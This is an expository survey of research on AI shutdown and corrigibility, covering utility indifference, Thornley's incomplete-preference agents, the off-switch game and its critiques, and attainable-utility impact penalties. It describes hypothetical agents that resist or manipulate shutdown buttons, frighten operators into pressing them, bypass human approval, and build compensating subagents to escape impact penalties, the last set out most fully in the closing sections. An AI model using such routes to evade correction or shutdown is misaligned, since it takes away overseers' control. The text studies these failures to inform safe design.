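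Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered requiring the agent's assumed chance of a button press to match the real chance. Under the simplest form of this rule, the agent may never settle on an action. Suppose an asteroid strike is 99% likely and the agent assumes a 10% chance of a press. Pressing the button only if the asteroid hits then seems to cut the chance of a strike to 10%, but this plan raises the real chance of a press to 99%. Once the agent assumes 99%, it does better to press the button only if the asteroid misses. That lowers the real chance of a press to 1%, so the first plan looks best again.

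Their actual proposal used the do() operator, devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The expression do(no press) means imagining that something outside the world set the button to "unpressed", regardless of what the coin or the arm did. Learning that nobody pressed the button can give the agent evidence about the coin, but imagining it this way does not, so the coin still has a 50% chance of landing heads. Building the arm is then worth 5, the same as watching, so the agent has no reason to build it.

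*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth, 2024) combines this idea with a form of bargaining. The proposed AI contains two agents. One maximises U_N and plans as if do(no press) were true, while the other maximises U_S and plans as if do(press) were true. Each can veto any action, in which case the AI falls back on a default. Each is also certain that it is right about the button, so they agree that whichever turns out to be wrong will hand over control. The second agent should veto building machines that ignore the button, since these would do worse than the default by its standards. The design therefore aims to meet the requirement that utility indifference failed most clearly.

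One commenter offered a counterexample with three equally likely cases: the button gets pressed, it doesn't get pressed, or the AI gains control of it. U_N is 6 and U_S is −6 in the third case, and both are 0 in the other two. If the AI leaves the button unpressed in that third case, the average of U_N given no press rises from 0 to 3, and the average of U_S given a press rises from −3 to 0, so both agents would agree to manipulate the button. Wentworth replied that this calculation used ordinary conditional probability instead of do(). The commenter agreed and could not find a similar flaw in the design as written.

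A more damaging objection was that the AI would bet heavily that the state of the button has nothing to do with whether a person presses it, and could lose money to anyone who knew better. Wentworth accepted this but said that people should expect a corrigible agent to be inefficient in some ways. His first idea for a fix was to add a third internal agent that tries only to make money from the other two by betting with accurate beliefs. He did not know whether this agent would have a reason to interfere with the button.

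Another commenter pointed out that the second agent might veto every long-term investment. Suppose an investment costs 1 now and pays 10 in each later period. An agent certain of imminent shutdown would count only the cost. Wentworth answered that U_S need not count costs the same way U_N does. This is true, but the designer still has to find a U_S that allows useful investments and blocks dangerous ones. Wentworth also acknowledged that the AI would not particularly care if its actions happened to kill the people who operate the button.

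### Why the bad bets keep coming back

The impossibility proof, which was online by June 2023, suggests that a better formula will not remove the betting problem. The proof concerns two conditions on an agent's choices. Under "sane pure bets", if two actions lead to the same chance of an event, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility. Under "weak indifference", the agent prefers one action to another if it is better given that the event happens and also better given that it doesn't. An agent that violates the second condition will sometimes give up utility to change the chance of the event.

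In the post's example, Northland and Southland are at war. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier argues for peace so well that whichever country he visits will probably surrender, and he charges 0.1 to carry a bet against that country.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Value if Northland wins | Value if Southland wins | Chance Northland wins | Expected value |
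|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the courier is going to Northland, sane betting requires the agent to prefer backing Southland, which is worth 0.8, to backing Northland, which is worth 0.1. But weak indifference requires it to prefer sending him to Southland with the same bet, because that saves the fee whoever wins. With the courier going to Southland, sane betting requires the agent to prefer backing Northland. Weak indifference then requires it to prefer sending that bet to Northland, which was the starting point. These preferences form a cycle, so no agent with consistent preferences can satisfy both conditions. The proof extends to any utility function that values at least two outcomes differently,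 and the event could equally be someone pressing a shutdown button.

One commenter questioned whether sane betting is desirable. Suppose an AI is meant to make people more intelligent. It can run careful studies, or release a virus that raises intelligence and also makes everyone love the AI. If neither plan is likely to lead to a shutdown, an AI that bets sanely favours the plan that scores higher on U_N, which could be the virus. This is a good reason not to insist on sane betting when U_N may be wrong, but it does not make the paperclip bet more sensible, since there the agent loses what it was meant to produce. The post recommends looking for agents that break one of the conditions in limited and predictable ways.

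### Thornley's theorems and his proposal

The philosopher Elliott Thornley took a similar approach to the problem as a whole. His paper *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent a press of the button, even at a cost. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists six assumptions behind the first theorem. Most are standard in decision theory, such as that preferences do not go round in circles. The last is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

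Thorstad does not dispute the proof, but he doubts it shows that dangerous agents would be hard to switch off. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI could take a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. The same idea is behind the off-switch game, a model in which a machine defers to a better-informed human. An AI that cares about people's wishes might also object to blocking the button after such a request, which would violate the sixth assumption. This is an assumption gap in an argument for pessimism. Thornley had argued that it would be difficult to train an AI to dislike interfering with the button, and Thorstad's reply assumes an AI that already cares a fair amount about what people want.

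Thornley's own solution drops a different assumption, that the agent's preferences are complete. A person's preferences are incomplete if, for example, they prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint but have no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint. If they were exactly indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, they should prefer mint with chips to pistachio.

In 2025 Thornley proposed POST, short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, ending when it shuts down. The agent can prefer one ten-day life to another, but has no preference between a ten-day life and a twenty-day life, however good or bad either is. Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses between them at random.

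To see how this might prevent resistance, suppose an agent can collect 3 coins in a short life or 10 in a long one, and the two are equally likely. It can pay 1 coin to block the button, which raises the chance of a long life to 90%. An ordinary coin maximiser blocks the button because doing so raises its expected total from 6.5 coins to 8.3 (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 9). With some further conditions, Thornley's agent ignores how likely each length is. Blocking would leave it with 2 coins instead of 3 in a short life and 9 instead of 10 in a long one, so it leaves the button alone. This would work even if the agent wanted something useless, such as paperclips. Thornley presents it as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to make an AI do what people want and to make it dislike resisting shutdown.

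But weak indifference requires the agent to leave the button alone for this reason, so the impossibility proof implies that Thornley's agent will sometimes bet badly. Suppose it gives short and long lives equal weight, and someone offers a bet that pays 3 after a long life and costs 1 after a short one. The agent values the bet at +1, but if the real chance of a short life is 90%, the bet is worth −0.6. Different weights would lead to different mistakes.

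Thornley argues that the agent would not resist shutdown at random, even though it chooses randomly between lives of different lengths. Resisting usually changes only the odds of each length, so a short or a long life is possible whether or not the agent resists. The agent can therefore compare the two options length by length, and it chooses not to resist because resisting would leave it worse off at each length. Another worry is that other people could exploit the agent's incomplete preferences through a series of trades that leaves it worse off, which would give it a reason to complete them. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it.

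Critics had found other problems with an earlier version, which Thornley posted in February 2024 as *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*. One commenter objected that the agent would have to take bizarre possibilities seriously, such as people leaving it switched on after it had done something appalling. The commenter also thought that tricking people would often help the agent pursue its goal and would prevent shutdown as a side effect, even if the agent did not value staying on longer.

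Another post, *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, raised an objection called trammelling. An agent might leave the overall chance of shutdown unchanged but choose the circumstances in which it happens. Suppose staying on is worth 10 on Mondays and 2 on Tuesdays, and people normally shut the agent down on Mondays. If the agent gets them to switch to Tuesdays, it stays on just as often but gains more. In the discussion, one participant defended the proposal by replying that it already ranks every kind of resistance below not resisting. Another was fairly optimistic that researchers could overcome the problem, but warned that changing the agent's decision rule might not be enough.

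Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, tested the idea by training simple agents to collect coins on a grid. They reduced the reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, and the agents learned to vary the length while collecting close to the most coins possible for each. Thorstad objects that an agent can succeed by this measure and still collect fewer coins than it could have. Suppose a short life yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100. An agent that chooses between them at random averages 50.5 coins, yet gets full marks because it did as well as possible for each length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledged that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. An agent that does not value a longer life will incur some loss of this kind, and whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown.

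### An AI that wants to be switched off

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson's *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025) proposes an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, instead of one that is indifferent to shutdown. People could get useful work out of it by making shutdown the reward for finishing a task. If it became powerful enough to reach the button without doing the work, it would shut itself down.

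*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a simpler design of this kind, considered by Martin and colleagues (2016), in which an agent receives a negative reward in every state except shutdown, where it receives zero. The agent shuts down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful. Goldstein and Robinson's design avoids this only if people can keep the agent away from the button until it has done the work. An agent kept away from the button has the incentive that Soares and colleagues described, to frighten people into pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that developers can overcome this problem, but their design depends on the agent finding honest work an easier route to shutdown than threats.

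### Whether anyone has already solved it

Koen Holtman, who has written several papers on corrigibility, thinks later work has mostly solved the technical problem. In his view, the 2015 paper failed because it used conditional probability where it needed a counterfactual of the kind do() expresses, and it then helped create a myth that corrigibility is extremely hard. He says his own papers work out Armstrong's method in enough detail to implement it, with proofs. He also points out that MIRI, where most of the 2015 authors worked, never proved that corrigibility was impossible; the paper showed only that certain designs fail.

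When someone recommended Holtman's 2019 paper in the comments on the 2024 proposal, Wentworth spent about an hour on it and concluded that it basically didn't work. He thought Holtman's agent would still build successors that resist shutdown, and guessed that a proof to the contrary contained a mistake. The commenter replied that Holtman had published a simulation in which the agent could build such successors but did not. Rather than spend a day or two simplifying the paper to find the suspected error, Wentworth suggested a test case. The agent must build either a machine that makes petrol cars forever or one that switches to electric cars when someone presses the button. He predicted that the agent would build the petrol-only machine.

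Wentworth's prediction follows from the reasoning that broke utility indifference, but guessing where a proof goes wrong does not refute it. Working through the car example would settle the question better than his hour of reading or the commenter's confidence in the proofs. Other readers accepted that Holtman might have solved the problem on paper, but doubted that this would tell developers how to train a real AI. Holtman replied that people can only speculate about this until such an AI exists. Others have since claimed success. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method that applies to any goal and is meant to satisfy four of the five requirements, with an extension for the one about building new agents.

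MIRI's own account is more pessimistic. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (Raemon, 2025) reposts parts of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall running workshops on the shutdown problem for mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but "nobody came up with a really good idea". They add that the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory. Even so, they take the difficulties in simple models as a sign that real systems will have them too.

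The workshops are hard to weigh as evidence, because the account leaves out how many people took part and how long they worked. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI also spent about five hours in meetings trying to define corrigibility and failed, but one of them doubted that this showed much about how hard the task was. A commenter on Raemon's post said that justifying MIRI's confidence would take something like 20 papers, each relaxing the assumptions in a different way. The 2015 paper covered only agents that maximise expected utility, and Thornley's proposal is an attempt to avoid that restriction.

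Another reader took the story of the workshops as a challenge. He had an idea within seconds, found no fault in it after a few more minutes and published a short post. A forum member then suggested comparing the idea with Armstrong's old papers, and it turned out to be very similar to utility indifference, with a known fix for managing the news. The reader took the post down because the idea was not new, but he still thought it fully solved the narrow problem of switching between two goals.

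In his example, Bob is crossing London to reach Tower Bridge and earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. If Alice presses a button, he must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and his pay changes to make up for any difference in travel time. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral when she presses it, he gets an extra £10. Bob therefore has no reason to interfere with the button. He also would not spend even a second to stay close to both places. This is the same failure that Soares and colleagues had found with the machines on the building site, though the reader presented it as a sign of Bob's complete indifference. Bob would refuse a one-minute detour that would save him three hours if he were sent to St Paul's, because his pay would cover the three hours, and Alice would have to wait.

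## Dropping an assumption from a safety proof

Utility indifference at best leaves an agent with no reason to care whether anyone presses its shutdown button. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) wanted an AI that would prefer to let a person decide whether to switch it off. They proved that an AI will have this preference if it is unsure what the person wants and the person chooses rationally.

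The main critics of this result accept the proof. They list the conditions it depends on, remove one, and work out what the AI would then do. If the AI stops deferring, they have found an assumption gap.

### The off-switch game

A robot is trying to maximise a person's utility. It has a plan worth U to the person, but only the person knows U. The robot can disable its off switch and carry out the plan without asking. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

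Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. A rational person allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the robot's expected utilities are:

- acting: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2
- deferring: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

In general, the advantage of deferring over the next best choice is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

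The first quantity is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. Here they are 0.6 and 0.4, so Δ is 0.4. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure its plan is good gains by asking, though only slightly (0.99 against 0.98).

The robot benefits from deferring because the person's decision depends on whether the plan is good. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.1 and the robot would do better to act.

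People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e

The expected value of deferring falls below the 0.2 expected from acting once the person's error rate, e, exceeds 0.4, which is also the robot's chance of being wrong. When a plan is worth either +1 or −1, a robot that would otherwise act defers only if the person is less likely to be mistaken than the robot is. The result therefore still holds when the person makes some errors, but a robot that is 99% sure of its plan stops deferring once the person errs more than 1% of the time.

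Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar pattern using a model in which people err mostly when little is at stake. They thought a robot should sometimes refuse to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Designers also cannot avoid the problem by making the robot doubt everything, because a robot with too little confidence in its judgements becomes less useful.

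Besides a fairly reliable person, the argument needs the following:

- The AI is trying to maximise the person's utility.
- The AI has the right scoring function and sensible starting beliefs about what the person wants.
- The person's decision is the AI's only way to learn more.
- The person knows everything relevant that the AI knows.
- The AI values information in the way that standard decision theory requires.

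The first condition is already hard to meet. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes getting an AI to optimise a human's utility function as a difficult open problem. The critics mostly assume this condition is met and drop one of the others.

### An error in the scoring function

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what would happen if the programmers made a mistake. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the wider framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, an AI learns what a person wants from the person's behaviour. Researchers now often call such models assistance games.

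In one of Carey's scenarios, an AI chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky option is worth either 2 or −50, so an AI with the correct formula has good reason to listen to the person.

But there is a 10% chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign. The faulty AI assigns the risky option a value of either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice. It takes the risky option and then ignores an instruction to shut down. There is a 5% chance that the formula is faulty and θ is 1, and this possibility alone lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person's expected value is negative whatever instructions they give.

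The faulty AI is still uncertain about some of what the person wants, but the person's objections cannot correct it because it is certain about the part it has wrong.

Carey then considered an AI with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. The person can now order the safe option first and shutdown second. A working AI delivers a value of 1 and a faulty one shuts down, so the expected value is 0.9. The rule fails if the AI can avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works. Compensating the AI for shutdown, as utility indifference does, helps when avoiding the button slightly lowers the AI's utility, but fails when avoiding it slightly raises that utility, for example because the AI can use the button's parts for something else.

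Defenders of the proof can reply that every method fails if somebody builds it wrongly. Carey partly accepted this. In a passage that MIRI quoted in its announcement, *New paper*, he agreed that some part of the system must work for a shutdown button to work. But the off-switch proof needs both the scoring function and the starting beliefs to be right, whereas Carey wanted a small module that engineers could check thoroughly and that would work even if the rest of the system was wrong. People use a shutdown button when other safeguards have failed, so it should depend on as few of them as possible. The defenders' reply does not address this. Carey had no complete alternative, though, since he had shown how an AI could get round the hard-coded rule.

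### When the AI has nothing left to learn

Even without a programming error, the AI's reason to defer shrinks as it learns. Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports a short debate about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper and founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

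Suppose the AI in the earlier example becomes certain that its plan is worth +1. Acting is then worth 1 and deferring is worth 1 − e. The AI therefore acts if there is any chance that the person will err, and has no preference if there is none. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved this themselves. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when people are not fully rational, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

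An AI may also have a reason to resist before it reaches that point. It could block the switch, keep studying the person, and decide later. If the person errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 0.5. Blocking the switch would be worth 0.6 if the AI could then learn for certain, by watching the person, whether the plan is good. The original game leaves out this option because the person's decision is the only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out this limitation in their conclusion.

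The 2022 article describes an AI with three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer screams and lunges for the off switch. The AI could accept shutdown and hope that people go on to make something it values, but it does better by staying on, finding out that their favourite colour is red, and filling the universe with red paperclips.

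Russell objected that this could happen only if the designers had given zero probability to everything people really want. He said a properly designed AI would start with a wide range of possibilities and act cautiously and ask permission as it narrowed them down. If its final beliefs were slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9% of the value a perfect AI would give them, he thought they would probably still be much better off than without its help. On this view, an AI that has learned people's preferences well enough may not need an off switch.

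Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which may be long before it is certain. He expected any learning rule people now know how to write down to settle on something far from human values, not 0.1% away. If Russell did find a rule that worked, the resulting AI would be safe to leave in charge, but people would not necessarily be able to correct it.

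The debate depends on how wrong the AI's final beliefs would be, which neither side estimated. Russell's answer also does not explain how people would recognise an AI that had learned correctly. An AI that had learned the wrong values would be just as confident, and just as unwilling to shut down. The off-switch paper gives another reason to keep the switch, which applies even if the AI knows exactly what people want. The AI may not know a fact about the world that the person knows, and so choose a plan that the person knows would be disastrous.

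### When each side has private information

An AI may also know things that the person does not. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) gave each side private information and found that an AI may bypass even a perfectly rational person.

In their main example, an AI writes code to delete some of a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the AI knows whether the code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

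| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, the user learns nothing about its type from being asked. A user with version 2.0 expects an average payoff of +2 and approves, while a user with version 1.0 expects −1 and refuses. The overall expected payoff is 1.

The payoff is higher if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The user then knows that a request means the code is new, and approves it only on version 2.0. Old code yields 1 on average and new code yields 2.5, so the overall average is 1.75. An AI that serves the user as well as possible therefore runs code without asking half the time.

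In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI defers less when the user knows more. If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the best arrangement is for the AI to always ask, and the payoff is 1. If the user sees the whole number, the AI does best to run one type of code without asking, and the payoff rises to 4/3. With the extra information, the two of them can run the code in every case except the worst one, but only if the AI asks selectively.

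If the AI can tell the user everything it has observed, there is always an optimal arrangement in which it defers every time. In the first example, it would tell the user which type of code it had written, and the payoff would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues also found that a limited channel can make the AI defer less than it would with no channel at all. Full communication may not be feasible for an AI that knows far more than it could explain.

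An AI that bypasses people only when this benefits them may still be worth worrying about. Garber and colleagues argue that the payoffs in a model may leave out some of what people care about, so the arrangement with the highest payoff may not be the best one. They leave open how often such cases arise outside their examples.

### An AI that does not value the answer

The philosopher Sven Neth removed the remaining condition. The off-switch proof resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) points out that Good's theorem holds only if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly when it learns something.

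Designers might have reasons to build an AI that violates the first of these, such as one that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Such an agent sometimes prefers not to learn something, because the evidence could mislead it. That preference makes no difference in the basic game, where deferring to a rational, informed person never turns out worse than acting, but it matters once the person's answer might mislead.

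The second condition is hard for any real machine to meet, because revising beliefs exactly can take an impractical amount of computing. An AI that knows this should allow for mistakes. Suppose it is 99% sure that a plan is worth +1 rather than −1, but expects to misread the person's answer as its opposite 2% of the time. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.98, which is higher than the 0.97 from listening and following what it thinks it heard.

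Neth's second argument concerns misleading signals and applies even if the AI reasons perfectly. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking is worth 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, because of a bad phone line or because she is lying or deceiving herself, asking and obeying is worth

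0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

So Rob should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice, but at an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel even if she said no. Her refusal would have only about a 16% chance of being a mistake, but she would be 45 worse off on average if Rob failed to book a hotel she wanted, and only 5 worse off if it booked one she didn't want. An AI that values information therefore won't necessarily obey the answer it gets.

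The natural defence is that Rob is right not to defer if Alice is unreliable, and Neth agrees, provided that Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable. But designers turned to the off-switch game because they did not know how to write down what people want. If Rob's obedience depends on its starting beliefs about what people want, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard. Carey's faulty formula posed a similar problem.

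Another reply is that failures to defer might be rare. Neth answers that people often send misleading signals, and that a single failure could be irreversible. He does not estimate how often an AI would refuse to defer, so his examples refute the guarantee without showing how risky such an AI would be.

### Rewarding deference directly

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, avoids several of these objections by rewarding deference itself. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". His AI adds up five terms, in descending order of weight:

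1. It scores +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. It loses points for changing whether the off switch works.
3. It scores +1 if everything it tells the person is true and −1 otherwise.
4. It loses points for changing which future options remain open, by a measure adapted from earlier work on attainable utility preservation.
5. It scores points for doing its task.

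The gaps between the weights must be large enough that the task can never outweigh the safety terms. If the task is worth between −1 and 1, for example, the weights could be 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. In the original plan, if the person errs 45% of the time, waiting is worth 0.15 and acting is worth 0.2, so the robot in the off-switch game would act. If we leave aside the middle three terms, Nayebi's AI scores 7.15 for waiting and −6.8 for acting, so it waits. Nayebi proves that in a single round the AI will always wait, tell the truth and keep the switch working, no matter how the two sides' information differs or how often the person errs.

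But obedience does not make the AI useful. If the person errs 70% of the time, the AI still waits, even though deferring is worth −0.1. Nayebi proves that an AI can be corrigible and harmful, or beneficial and incorrigible. To show that his AI benefits people on average, he assumes that they will switch it off whenever they should, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average. His proof of obedience therefore no longer requires a rational person, but his proof of benefit still does.

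The claim has narrowed since the first version. In 2025, Nayebi described the design as the first implementable framework for corrigibility and suggested ways to measure each term in existing language models. In the 2026 version, Nayebi dropped that description and wrote that the results are not a "turn-key solution" for current models. Developers would still have to train these five terms into an AI and measure them accurately.

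In a forum discussion, one reader suggested that "don't kill all the humans" belonged nearer the top of the list, since an off switch is useless if nobody is alive to press it. Nayebi replied that the fourth term already rules this out, because killing everyone would remove many ways to intervene later. Whether it does depends on which future options the designers tell the AI to preserve, and his proofs leave most of that choice open.

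The extension to many rounds has a more serious limitation. It covers AIs that build other agents, but assumes that each new agent inherits the same five terms. It also allows for small errors in measuring the terms and in planning, and puts an upper limit on the chance of a safety failure. This limit depends on γ, the value the AI gives to a reward one round from now compared with the same reward today. The proof requires

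Δ₃ > 2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)

The αs are the five weights, B is the most the task can be worth in a round, and Δ₃ is a safety margin that is always smaller than α₄. The rules about gaps between the weights make the sum in brackets more than 4.5 times α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if 9γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 0.1. With the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, γ must be below about 0.024.

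Even then, the upper limit on the chance of failure grows more than tenfold with each extra round. To give the same assurance over ten rounds as over one, the errors would have to be over a billion times smaller. The guarantee of benefit over many rounds is weaker still, because it requires the AI to achieve the maximum task value in every round and allows no error at all.

This theorem does not cover more patient agents, though they might also be safe. An agent that values the next round less than a tenth as much as the current one has little reason to plan ahead, but researchers worry about agents that resist shutdown because of what they could achieve later.

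## Letting the AI build a second agent

Nayebi's guarantee for many rounds assumes that every agent his AI builds will inherit the AI's own five terms. Without that assumption, an AI could obey all its rules and still build a machine that has none. As a general test, critics suppose that an agent has the parts and skill to build a second agent (a subagent), and ask whether the rule on the first still prevents harm. This test exposed serious flaws in impact penalties, which subtract points from an AI's score when it has large effects on the world.

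### Measuring impact by what the agent could do

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote such a design as

U = u − μR

Here u scores the task, such as curing cancer or filtering spam, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. The intent was for u to have a ceiling that the AI could get close to fairly easily, and for R to have none, so that doing the task a little better could never make up for an enormous impact.

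R is hard to define without listing everything the AI must not break. In 2018 Alex Turner, a doctoral student who posted on LessWrong as TurnTrout, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which tracks how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals. A big change in that ability, up or down, suggests a big impact. Spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, and a robot that has seized a factory could do far better than before at almost any goal.

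Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the penalty for taking action a in situation s as

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The symbol ∅ means doing nothing this turn. Qᵢ is the most the agent could expect to score on auxiliary goal i if it made a given move now and then pursued only goal i. The formula adds up how much the move would change each Qᵢ, compared with doing nothing. It divides this sum by the total the agent could expect to score across the auxiliary goals after doing nothing, multiplies the result by a number λ, and subtracts that penalty from the reward for the main task. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent facing shutdown would gain abilities by hiding from its operators.

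The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and found that as few as five discouraged side effects in a small grid world.

### The choice of baseline

An impact penalty also needs a baseline, the state of the world against which it measures the agent's effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed how a poor choice of baseline creates bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant has a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it, because the penalty would count the eaten dish as a change. The inaction baseline, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, removes that incentive. But under this baseline, an agent rewarded for saving a vase that is about to fall off a belt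 will collect the reward and then put the vase back to break, since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

At each step, Turner's stepwise baseline compares the agent's action with doing nothing that turn, given everything the agent has already done. The agent receives one penalty for saving the vase and has no reason to undo its work. The penalty for doing nothing is always zero.

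Comparing outcomes only one turn ahead can miss delayed effects. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent that disables its off switch now can expect a score of 250 on the auxiliary goal of staying on. If it waits a turn, it can still disable the switch, so it can expect 249. The penalty is therefore 1, when it should be about 250. To address this, they simulated several turns of inaction after each choice and compared the results. With this addition, AUP passed all five of their grid-world tests, including the one that tested whether the agent would leave its off switch alone.

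### Armstrong's second agent

In early 2020 Stuart Armstrong, who had also proposed utility indifference, published a series of posts arguing that an agent could escape the penalty by building another agent. An *Appendix* to the series describes a robot that must reach a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the way contain teleporters, and the penalty is meant to stop the robot from gaining the power to teleport. The penalty works on the robot itself, which zigzags along the corridor, always staying two moves from a teleporter. But the robot could build a second robot, stand still, and let that one teleport to the button.

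Suppose a factory robot's main goal is to make paperclips, and its two auxiliary goals are painting walls and stacking crates. After doing nothing, it could score 10 on painting or 6 on stacking. Filling one order of paperclips is worth 0.2 in reward, controlling the whole factory is worth 1, and λ is 1. The formula divides each penalty by 10 + 6 = 16.

| Action | Painting | Stacking | Penalty | Reward minus scaled penalty |
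|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Fill one order | 9.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Take over the factory | 40 | 26 | 50 | −2.1 |
| Build an obedient robot that takes over | 40 | 26 | 50 | −2.1 |
| Build a compensating robot that takes over | 10 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

If the first robot starts painting, the compensating robot helps or hinders it just enough to keep the painting score at 10. If the first robot starts stacking, it does the same to keep the stacking score at 6. Otherwise, it takes over the factory and makes paperclips. It never has to balance both goals at once, because each Q-value measures how well the first robot would do if it pursued a single goal. In fact, the first robot does nothing from then on, which incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline, whatever the compensating robot does.

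In his 2018 post, Turner wrote that creating a powerful successor "is basically just as impactful as being that successor agent". The fourth row of the table supports this claim. The first robot's abilities rise if it can use the new robot, and fall if the new robot refuses to help and takes resources. Armstrong's attack works only if the new robot leaves those abilities exactly unchanged. Someone replying to Turner in the 2018 discussion had already suggested such a robot, which would put back whatever it took and cancel out any hindrance. Turner had also heard a related scheme while visiting MIRI that summer, so Armstrong's attack was a rediscovery.

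In 2018 he responded by adding a rule called intent verification, which imposes a penalty large enough to rule out any action that does not make the main goal easier to achieve than doing nothing would. The 2019 formula does not include this rule. The rule might not have stopped the compensating robot, since building a tireless paperclip-maker helps make paperclips.

### What the attack needs

Armstrong's argument depends on several conditions:

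- The penalty refers only to the first agent's abilities, and the auxiliary goals do not depend directly on whether a second agent exists.
- The second agent can see what the first is doing and is capable enough to hold its scores steady.
- The first agent can finish the second without incurring a large penalty at some stage of the work.
- The comparison does not look far enough ahead to catch what the second agent will do.

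Armstrong thought the third condition was the most open to criticism. In his examples, the robot builds the second one without legs, gives it a program that is hard to change, and attaches the legs last. The order matters because a half-finished robot that could still take any program would make its builder more powerful. He had no proof that a safe order of work always exists, but he argued that nobody had shown this to be impossible and that a superintelligent agent would probably find one. In the toy worlds, where every condition holds, the attack exposes a flaw in the formula, but its success with a real machine is a plausible conjecture.

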